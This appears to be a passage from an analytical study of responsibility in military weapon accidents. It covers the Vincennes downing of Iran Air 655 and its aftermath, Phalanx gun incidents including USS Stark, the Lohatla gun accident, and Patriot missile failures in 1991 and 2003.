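The captain's adviser on air threats was the only officer whose conduct a reviewer openly questioned. Crist wrote that his performance "leaves room for question". Rogers had trusted him more than anyone else to assess the aircraft. In the last minute and 40 seconds, Crist wrote, the adviser told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship. He was relying on one or two petty officers, whose reports were growing louder and must have sounded increasingly hysterical. He made no attempt to confirm what they said. Crist thought the adviser's expectation of an attack had made the reports easier to believe.

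Crist then rejected Fogarty's recommendation that nobody face disciplinary or administrative action. The paragraph that gives his reason is blacked out. Crowe may have responded in paragraph 8 of his review, but that paragraph is missing from the released text.

Press reports identify the officer as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the proposed letter of censure faulted him for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain, which is almost exactly Crist's criticism. The same newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* attributed the proposal to Fogarty's panel, but Fogarty had recommended no action, so the letter probably came from Crist. One article describes the letter as only proposed and another says Lustig's superiors had already issued it, but they agree that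 Carlucci had it withdrawn.

The Navy classed the letter as non-punitive because it would not have gone into Lustig's personnel file. Carlucci argued that, after so much publicity, "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter". He was probably right about the effect, since newspapers around the world would have named Lustig as the man to blame. That was a reason to spare him the letter, but it left open whether he had deserved it. The decision to spare him surprised many naval officers, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

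Another objection to censuring Lustig alone is that Rogers had also given him the radio duties that, in Fogarty's view, made him worse at assessing the aircraft. Such a censure would have come close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, with one officer bearing the blame for a badly organized room. However, Lustig had more control than the operators Elish has in mind. He had a read-out in front of him, the rank to question the reports, and direct access to the captain.

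Stars and Stripes (1988), a newspaper for the American armed forces, commented a week later that by ordering no punishment, Carlucci had assured every captain in the Gulf that Washington would not second-guess him if he fired to protect his ship. The rules of engagement put the ship's safety above everything else, including the protection of neutral shipping. A government that wants captains to fire early has a reason not to punish one who does so mistakenly, even if his crew was careless. The lack of punishment is therefore weak evidence that nobody was at fault.

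### Decorations

Rogers gave up command of the Vincennes on 27 May 1989 and received the Legion of Merit at the ceremony. The award covered his whole command, which had begun in April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reported that Navy Secretary H. Lawrence Garrett, writing on behalf of President George Bush, praised Rogers's "superb professionalism" and exceptional leadership. Rogers then headed a tactical development and training group at Point Loma in San Diego. Navy officials called the transfer routine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Reassigned to Shore Duty* (1989).

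Lustig received a commendation medal. The Washington Post (1990) brought both awards to wider public attention the following spring and reported that neither citation mentioned the airliner. The newspaper described the Legion of Merit as the armed forces' second-highest peacetime award.

The citations do not support the common claim that the Navy decorated these men for shooting down Flight 655, and a medal at the end of a command is often given for the whole tour. It is still remarkable that the Navy honoured Rogers for his leadership of the ship without mentioning that the ship had killed 290 civilians by mistake under his command.

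### Iran's share, and the standing orders

Fogarty wrote that Iran "must share the responsibility" because it had let an airliner fly low over an area where its gunboats were fighting American ships. Crowe went much further, giving Iran the "principal responsibility" and calling its actions the proximate cause of the accident, a legal term for a cause connected closely enough to the harm to carry liability. He argued that Iran had started the gun battle, ignored repeated American warnings about flying in the Gulf, and allowed the aircraft to take off from a joint civil and military airfield into the fighting. He also called the aircraft's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the ship "significantly negligent".

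Part of this is fair, because Iranian military authorities had previously told the control tower at Bandar Abbas when fighting was under way nearby, and on 3 July they did not. When asked whether the air controllers would have known about the gunboats, Carlucci replied that it was not the Americans' job to make sure the Iranian military talked to the airport. He was right, but the Iranians had little time. The Vincennes's helicopter reported gunfire 32 minutes before the airliner took off, and the cruiser opened fire only four minutes before takeoff. The shorter copy of Fogarty's opinions says the hostilities had been going on "for several hours", which is true only if they include the gunboats' earlier harassment of merchant ships.

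Crowe's charge against the airliner's crew is much weaker. Fogarty had attributed their silence to how busy they were during the climb and to vague American warnings. Crowe approved those findings but still called the silence negligent. He held a civilian crew who did not know they were in danger to a stricter standard than he applied to the naval officers who misread their own instruments.

Fogarty's proposals for preventing another accident also put much of the burden on airliners. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume fixed-wing aircraft over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet, except for small aircraft that could not fly so high and announced themselves by radio. He also wanted airliners to climb to that height over land before crossing the water. Flight 655 was cleared to 14,000 feet for a half-hour trip, so it would have been too low even on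 an ordinary day. Crist rejected the message to Iran, saying the International Civil Aviation Organization was already dealing with the matter.

The American command could also be blamed. Its standing orders required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crist announced that he would have this guidance corrected. Thirteen days later, Crowe relied on the same practice to play down the F-14 mistake. Crowe did not draw this conclusion, but if he was right that the ship would have treated the airliner as hostile even without that mistake, then whoever wrote the order shared in causing the deaths, because it made ships presume that a scheduled airliner was an enemy until shown otherwise.

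The command had also sent its ships to the Gulf poorly equipped to recognise airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week, and Fogarty found that the ships lacked current information on the flights' timetables, routes and transponder codes. He added that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Crowe nevertheless defended sending an Aegis cruiser, because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on the coast and no American ship was better at countering them. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, said the report strengthened his belief that the government had put its crews in "a nearly impossible position".

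### Working as designed

Fogarty called the performance of Aegis excellent and said it "functioned as designed". Crowe agreed, and both had good evidence, since the recorded data were accurate and no equipment fault contributed to the shooting. But testing whether a system works as designed means comparing it with its specification, which cannot reveal a mistake in the specification itself, such as leaving out something users would need.

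Crowe's own recommendations suggest that there was a problem with the design of the Aegis displays. After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction of the shooting at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia, Crowe thought that the commanding officer needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that senior officers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays, and he asked the Navy to examine whether those screens could show that an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty had already asked the Navy to reconsider the design so that the screens could show altitude.

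Fogarty also asked for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the aircraft an operator had selected, instead of staying where the operator had put it. This would have removed the flaw that probably led the operator to attribute a military reply from the airfield to Flight 655. He wanted to know, too, why one of the internal voice circuits, which the crew used to share reports about the aircraft, had reportedly degraded under heavy use.

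These proposals match the errors closely. A large screen that showed the climb would have let the captain see that the report of a descent was wrong. Crowe presented the proposals as refinements, which is consistent with thinking the original design acceptable. But since he asked for that display, he must have thought it would help a captain in Rogers's position, even though he doubted that the altitude error had been decisive.

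In October 1988, psychologists who study judgement and teamwork, among them Baruch Fischhoff, Richard Nisbett and Robert Helmreich, told the House Armed Services Committee that existing research could have helped to avert the tragedy. If researchers had already described how people under pressure misread evidence to fit what they expect, the system's designers could have planned for that mistake, and calling it human error does not clear them of responsibility.

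The Aegis displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. It seems fair to call this a design fault, though the Navy may have written it into its requirements and the manufacturers then built what was ordered. Many of the consoles had an altitude read-out, but it gave only the current figure. To see a climb, an operator had to remember the previous figure and compare the two while guns were firing and books were falling off the desks. Showing the direction of change would have spared him that work and required no new sensor, since Aegis already had the data. The designers do have a reasonable defense. Several people on the ship read the altitude correctly, and showing it for every track on a large screen would have added to the clutter that Crowe complained about. It is also easier to see which number should have been prominent after an accident than before.

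The Navy had an interest in whether the crew or the Aegis system was blamed. Aegis was the main defence of its 14 carrier battle groups, and Time reported suspicions in Washington that officials had leaked the finding of human error to protect the system from criticism. Critics said that the Navy had never tested Aegis adequately and that the system suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. There is no evidence that anyone shaped the findings to protect Aegis, and the tapes supported the finding of human error well.

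### The families' lawsuits

Relatives of some of the dead sued in American courts, accusing the United States of operating the Vincennes negligently and the companies behind Aegis of supplying a defective design. In 1989 a federal district court in California dismissed one of these suits, *Nejad v. United States*, ruling that the shooting raised a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

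The main ruling came three years later, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992). The companies sued included General Electric, RCA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Judge Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, rejected the political-question argument. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had reviewed the Navy's seizure of two Spanish fishing boats during the war of 1898 and ordered their return. He reasoned that courts could therefore examine a military decision that had harmed civilians, even enemy civilians. The families were also asking only for money, which did not require a judge to direct any military operation.

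The families still lost because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state in its own courts without its consent. The United States consents to suits for many kinds of negligence in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not to claims arising from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". The Public Vessels Act, which allows suits over government ships, contains no such exception. Reinhardt read one into it because the exception in the Tort Claims Act would otherwise have had almost no effect on the Navy, which that act expressly mentions.

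The harder issue was whether July 1988 counted as a time of war, because Congress had not declared one. Reinhardt noted that it had not declared war in Korea, Vietnam or Kuwait either. He held that the exception applies when the government deliberately commits its forces to "an organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another country's military. The tanker war in the Gulf met that description. He added that the result would have been the same if the Vincennes had shot down the airliner on purpose, as long as whoever gave the order meant to further a military objective or defend lives. Under this rule, the United States cannot be held liable for carelessness in combat, however serious.

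Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this. First, tort law, the law of civil wrongs, makes people more careful by threatening them with liability, and Congress did not want sailors to be cautious or worry about lawsuits in battle. Second, tort law compensates innocent victims, but war produces so many that it would make little sense to compensate only the few harmed by American negligence. Third, tort law punishes, and few Americans would want to punish servicemen for what they did to save their own lives.

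Private companies have no sovereign immunity, so the court needed another reason to dismiss the claims against the makers of Aegis. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had held that exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act can also block claims against defence contractors, where liability would defeat the purpose of the exception. Reinhardt read the combatant-activities exception as partly meant to ensure that, in combat, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force. Holding the manufacturers liable would create the duty that Congress had meant to exclude. The exception therefore applied to combat activity itself, and protected the companies that supplied the weapons as well as the state that used them.

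This extension is open to question. Liability might make an officer hesitate during a missile attack, but an engineer designing a display years earlier faces no such danger, and more caution at that stage would be welcome. A judgment against a manufacturer also would not punish any serviceman. However, a company facing such claims would probably charge the government more to cover the risk, or add confirmation steps that could slow a crew down during a real attack. Reinhardt did not weigh these effects separately for contractors.

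His reasoning also depended on a doubtful description of the flight. He wrote that the airliner had failed to communicate its civilian status to the Vincennes. It had not answered the radio, but its transponder had sent a civil code from take-off, and Aegis had received it. He also said that the purpose of Aegis was surely not to protect "enemy forces or persons associated with those forces". That phrase poorly describes the passengers of a scheduled flight, who came from six nations, according to Fogarty.

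The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, according to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief. The lower courts had dismissed the claims before trial, so they never decided whether the crew had been negligent or the displays defective.

### Payment without liability

The Reagan administration had favoured compensating the families from the start, as an act of compassion and without accepting blame. Congress was reluctant. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said people were asking why America should pay while Iran held American hostages and had never compensated the victims of its own policies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reminded the committee that Reagan considered the shooting a justifiable act of defence.

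Iran brought its own case in May 1989 before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. It accused the United States of breaking treaties that protect civil aviation. The American law of sovereign immunity did not block this case, but the United States denied that the court had jurisdiction. The judges never ruled on that objection or on the shooting, because the two governments settled in February 1996.

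Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The remaining $70 million settled unrelated banking claims between the two countries. The United States expressed deep regret for the loss of life but did not admit legal liability, and Iran dropped its case.

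Nearly eight years after the shooting, the families had money from a state that denied owing it, and no court had found anyone at fault. The reasons given in 1988 for clearing the crew and the equipment do not fit together well. The reviewers cleared Aegis because the correct altitude was on the consoles for anyone to read, and they cleared the crew because nobody could be expected to check every figure in battle. If the figure was easy to read, the officers who did not look at it have less of an excuse, and if it was too hard to read in a battle, a display built for battles was badly designed. An investigator could divide the blame between the officers and the display's design, but it is difficult to see how both could escape it entirely. Crist thought at least one officer had fallen short, and Carlucci stopped the letter without disputing that, so the lack of any sanction in Lustig's case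 looks more like impunity than a responsibility gap.

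## Automatic guns: Phalanx and Oerlikon, 1987 to 2007

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires unless the crew stops it, whereas the Vincennes could not launch a missile at Flight 655 until several people had acted.

### How Phalanx works

Phalanx, the short-range gun against missiles, passed its operational tests aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, and production began the next year. Each mount combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with two radars and a computer. In automatic mode an engagement goes like this:

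1. The search radar detects an object.
2. The computer checks how the object is moving. It treats the object as a threat if it is closing fast enough and on a course that could bring it into the ship.
3. The second radar tracks the object and aims the gun.
4. The gun fires. The tracking radar follows both the target and the stream of rounds, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, calls this a closed loop.
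5. The computer assesses whether it has destroyed the target, ceases fire and resumes the search.

The second step carries most of the risk. Phalanx does not use IFF, and its early versions had no camera, so the computer could assess an object only by its movement. A friendly aircraft flying fast and low towards the ship could meet the same criteria as a missile. *Last line of defense*, published by the manufacturer, RTX, describes a partial remedy in the later Block 1B version, which has an infrared sensor and control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it.

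In manual mode the radars and computer do the same work, but the console only recommends firing and an operator has to fire the gun. This requires an attentive person at the console. In standby the gun has power but will not fire until somebody changes the setting, so that person also needs time to bring the gun into use.

General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) gives firing rates of 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. Even the lower rate is 50 rounds a second, so if an operator needs two seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the gun, it will have fired 100 rounds. Waiting for certainty is also dangerous, because an Exocet, the French anti-ship missile that hit USS Stark, flies at just under the speed of sound and covers its last nautical mile in about six seconds.

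### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) later released a heavily censored copy of the report under the Freedom of Information Act.

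The ship had ample warning. An American radar aircraft had reported the Mirage about an hour before the attack, and at 8.15 pm Captain Glenn Brindel told his tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to keep a close eye on it. The Stark's own radar picked it up at 8.58. Five minutes later an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and Moncrief replied, "No, wait". At 9.05 the Mirage turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed the turn until 9.07, about when the pilot fired his first missile. It hit at 9.09, and the second followed within 30 seconds.

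Phalanx was on standby throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 with a senior technician's permission, but neither man told Moncrief. When Moncrief ordered an ensign to take over the weapons control console, the ship's executive officer was sitting there and had to get up first. Nobody took the gun off standby, even to put it in manual mode, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

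The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports a different account from Brindel, who said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said there had been no time to switch it to automatic. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were puzzled, because a gun in manual should still have sounded an alarm. Sharp's finding that it was on standby may explain why no alarm sounded. However, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a magazine analysis from May 1988, says that Phalanx began to search even on standby, but that there was no sign it detected the missiles.

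Leaving automatic mode off did weaken the Stark's defenses, because that mode would have made up for the missing operator. Even in automatic mode, the ship might still have been hit. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, close to the edge of the area the gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The crew had not fired Phalanx for calibration since 22 March because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. A badly connected wire had also made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently.

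The U.S. Naval Institute argues that Moncrief should have set Phalanx to automatic, locked on the fire-control radar and altered course as soon as the Mirage turned. Its best evidence is how the destroyer USS Coontz responded when a Mirage approached it three days earlier. The Coontz's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile and armed the launchers for chaff, the metal-coated strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Stark's crew had four minutes from the Mirage's turn to the first hit, which was enough time to act if they had been watching.

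Sharp blamed the officers. The released version of his report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, said that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". Brindel replied in a letter to two defence newspapers, admitting deficiencies in the watch but blaming the ship's radars and electronics, which he said "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. His complaint about the equipment had some basis, since one automatic tracking system was out of order and the gun's wiring was faulty. But he had known about the gun's test failures and had not formally reported them, and no radar fault explains why nobody was operating Phalanx.

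A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, and the Navy charged both with dereliction of duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that both received reprimands and left the service. Sharp also recommended that the United States claim all its damages from Iraq. An early estimate put the cost of repairs at $142 million.

### What the Stark changed in the Gulf

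Sharp's report confirms that the Navy modified its rules of engagement after the attack, but it does not give the new text. Under the older rules, which dated partly from August 1986, captains were already responsible for protecting their ships. The line in Rogers's 1988 orders about not absorbing a first attack was also in these older rules. Sharp considered the old rules sufficient for the Stark to defend itself.

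If he was right, Brindel already had the authority he needed, but no one expected him to use it. The U.S. Naval Institute makes this argument. Iraq was almost an ally, its aircraft flew over American ships daily, and the command worried about political incidents, such as shooting down an Iraqi pilot who meant no harm. After 37 deaths and two ruined careers, captains had good reason to think they were expected to use that authority.

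Two senior officers, Crist and Crowe, reviewed the investigations of both the Stark and the Vincennes. The Navy reprimanded officers of the Stark who had failed to fire at a real attacker, but a year later it disciplined nobody for firing at an airliner. The cases differ because the Stark's watch was inattentive, while the Vincennes's was in a gun battle. Even so, a captain comparing them could reasonably conclude that holding fire was riskier for both his ship and his career.

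### A falling drone, a chaff cloud and a towing aircraft

Brindel had feared that Phalanx would fire at something harmless, and three later accidents support his concern. Most public accounts of these accidents are short and second-hand, and none gives the kind of minute-by-minute evidence that Sharp and Fogarty collected. The details below are the ones usually reported.

| Accident | Mode | What the gun fired at | Reported cause |
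|---|---|---|---|
| USS Iwo Jima, 1989 | Not clearly reported | A target drone that the gun had already hit | The gun engaged the drone again as it fell, with the Iwo Jima in the line of fire |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Automatic target acquisition | Chaff | The gun locked onto chaff that the Missouri had launched |
| US Navy A-6, 1996 | An officer ordered the gun to fire | The aircraft towing the target | The officer gave the order too early |

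During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx gun on the cargo ship USS El Paso shot down a drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. On the usual account, the gun worked as designed, because the falling drone was still a moving object within range. Its computer could not account for a friendly ship behind the target. Someone on the El Paso could have held fire until the line was clear, but once the gun re-engaged, the crew would have had only a second or two to stop it.

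The Missouri accident happened off Kuwait in February 1991, after Iraq fired Silkworm missiles at allied ships. The battleship launched chaff to protect itself, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one. It is unclear why the computer treated the chaff as a threat, since drifting strips of foil should fail a test of speed and course. Real missiles were in the air, so the Jarrett's crew had a strong reason to leave the gun in automatic.

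In June 1996, an A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri in the Pacific when the ship's Phalanx locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The investigation reportedly found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of range. The machine did choose the wrong target, as writers often point out, but of the three cases, this is the one in which a person most clearly had time to prevent the shot.

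### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

An Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The first press reports described a computerised gun firing out of control. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote in *9 killed in army horror* that it fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

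The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. In electric mode, a computer keeps these guns within preset safety boundaries, but that day they were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in under a second.

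Official figures for the burst vary. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that it lasted an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) attributed a figure of eight shells in two seconds to Lekota. Guns of this type fire about nine rounds a second from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shots from one barrel would have taken around two seconds. On any of these figures, nobody could realistically have intervened once the gun began to swing.

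The army initially looked into a software fault, although its spokesman told reporters he assumed the fault was mechanical, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The army's board of inquiry, led by a retired general, Johan Jooste, concluded that the failure was mechanical. According to the minister's summary of its findings, reported in *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the connection on gun 124 between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. This fits the sudden swing, but the summary does not explain how the gun could turn if the crew had clamped it as described.

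The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, which suggests a wider problem with design or maintenance. Lekota blamed the manufacturer, which he would not name. He said a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the company had neither told South Africa nor explained how to correct or maintain the part. He did not know whether the company accepted responsibility, and no public reply from it is known. In 2014 Rheinmetall, Oerlikon's successor, won a contract to modernise the army's air defence artillery, as Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* reported.

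The army and the police both ruled out negligence, but Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been some. He believed the crew had not fitted end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside its permitted arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit. Young was not part of the inquiry, but even if a broken part made the gun turn, the army would still have to explain why nothing stopped it from pointing at its own soldiers.

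Inexperience is a weaker explanation. It was the soldiers' first day of the exercise with live ammunition, but another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of the eight guns two days earlier without an accident, and the crew's training is not listed as a cause in any of the published findings. The timing of the repair deserves more attention because the gun failed as soon as the technicians had finished, but the published findings do not cover whether their work contributed.

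Outsiders could not check the board's reasoning. Lekota had promised to publish the results, but his spokesman later said the full report would probably stay closed, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that the soldiers' union had asked for independent ballistics experts to certify the guns. The board recommended that the guns be redesigned and tested again before the army accepted them.

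On the official account, no computer was choosing targets at Lohatla, so it is a poor example of a machine choosing its own victims. The findings also do not point to a responsibility gap, because the manufacturer could fairly be held responsible if it knew of a dangerous fault and kept quiet, and so could the army if it left out the end-stops. Neither claim has been publicly tested.

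## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the attack also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot fired at the missile. By then, the Army office that maintained Patriot's software had known for two weeks about the fault blamed for the failure, had written a correction and had warned the crews. In the Lohatla case, by contrast, South Africa's defence minister accused a manufacturer of keeping quiet about a dangerous fault.

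### The rounding error

The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for the US Congress. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation against the computer code.

Once Patriot's radar detects an object that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be on the radar's next scan. It then sets a range gate, a window of airspace around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it, ignoring anything outside. Unlike the IFF range gate on the Vincennes, this gate moved automatically, but the computer calculated its position from an inaccurate time.

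The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a position, the computer had to convert that count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and its digits run 0.000110011... without end. The computer was a 1970s design that held only 24 bits in each register, so it dropped the remaining digits. This lost about 0.000000095 of a second for every tenth counted. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

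| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the target was outside the gate and the system could no longer track it. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the Dhahran air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The distances in GAO's table imply a target speed of 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres a second) GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the gate would have shifted by about 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track the missile.

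The prediction depends on the interval between two clock readings, so nearly all of the error would have cancelled out if the computer had converted both readings in the same way. GAO does not explain why the error remained.

### A warning without a number

Israeli crews found the drift because they recorded how their Patriots performed. American commanders had portable recorders too, but did not use them because they feared causing an unexpected shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data that showed the gate shifting by 20 percent after eight hours. The office confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a correction was coming, but it did not say how many hours counted as very long. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February,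 the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

The designers can fairly say that they built Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, where a battery would operate for only a few hours before moving. Against a target flying at 1,500 miles per hour, the fastest they had planned for, eight hours of running would have shifted the gate by less than 20 metres. The Army then placed its batteries in fixed positions and used them against much faster targets, so someone needed to check whether the old assumptions still held.

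The Project Office is harder to excuse. A 20 percent shift after eight hours implies a 50 percent shift after 20 hours, when its own officials said the system would lose a Scud. They never made this calculation because they presumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. Restarting the system reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds, so a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have protected them until the software arrived. Alpha Battery must have been running since at least 21 February, the day the office sent its warning. One restart in the last few hours before the attack would have put the gate back in the right place.

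*Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on how software contributes to military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed Patriot. It adds that the upgrade did not get priority because specialists thought long running times were unlikely. The wrong assumption about running times supports the first claim. The dates fit the second less well, since the office released the correction within five days and then took ten more to get it to Dhahran.

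Even with an accurate clock, Patriot might not have saved the soldiers. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long dispute over how many Scuds Patriot actually stopped in 1991. But the clock error left the crew no chance to attempt an interception, and human override could not help because the system had not presented a target for anyone to accept or refuse.

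### The Tornado

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their task was again to stop ballistic missiles, and they were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one.

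At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, the British Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no answer and launched.

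Coalition aircraft carried two relevant kinds of IFF, one of which, Mode 4, was encrypted. A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not. Ground crew had checked it before engine start, and the navigator had checked his switches during the flight, yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge that night. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the airmen could not follow them without knowing that their IFF had failed.

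All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. The battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the Board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the machine was firing by itself. A data link would have shown the crew more of the surrounding air traffic, which the Board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The lack of a link may also explain the missing codes.

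The crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence summary says that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the override most likely to have worked. It would also have felt dangerous, because if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it would have been heading for the radar beside them.

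### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Machine Failing* dates the incident a day later and reports that the missile destroyed the battery, but the spokesman's account is closer in time to the event.

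In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the F-16 pilot had done the right thing and might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. If so, he made the same kind of mistake as the Tornado's attackers, firing in self-defence at a friend he could not identify. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode, but no other account confirms this. If it is true, nobody was at the console to notice the mistake, and only the F-16's missile could have stopped a launch.

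On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

Central Command published a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre coordinating the batteries, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

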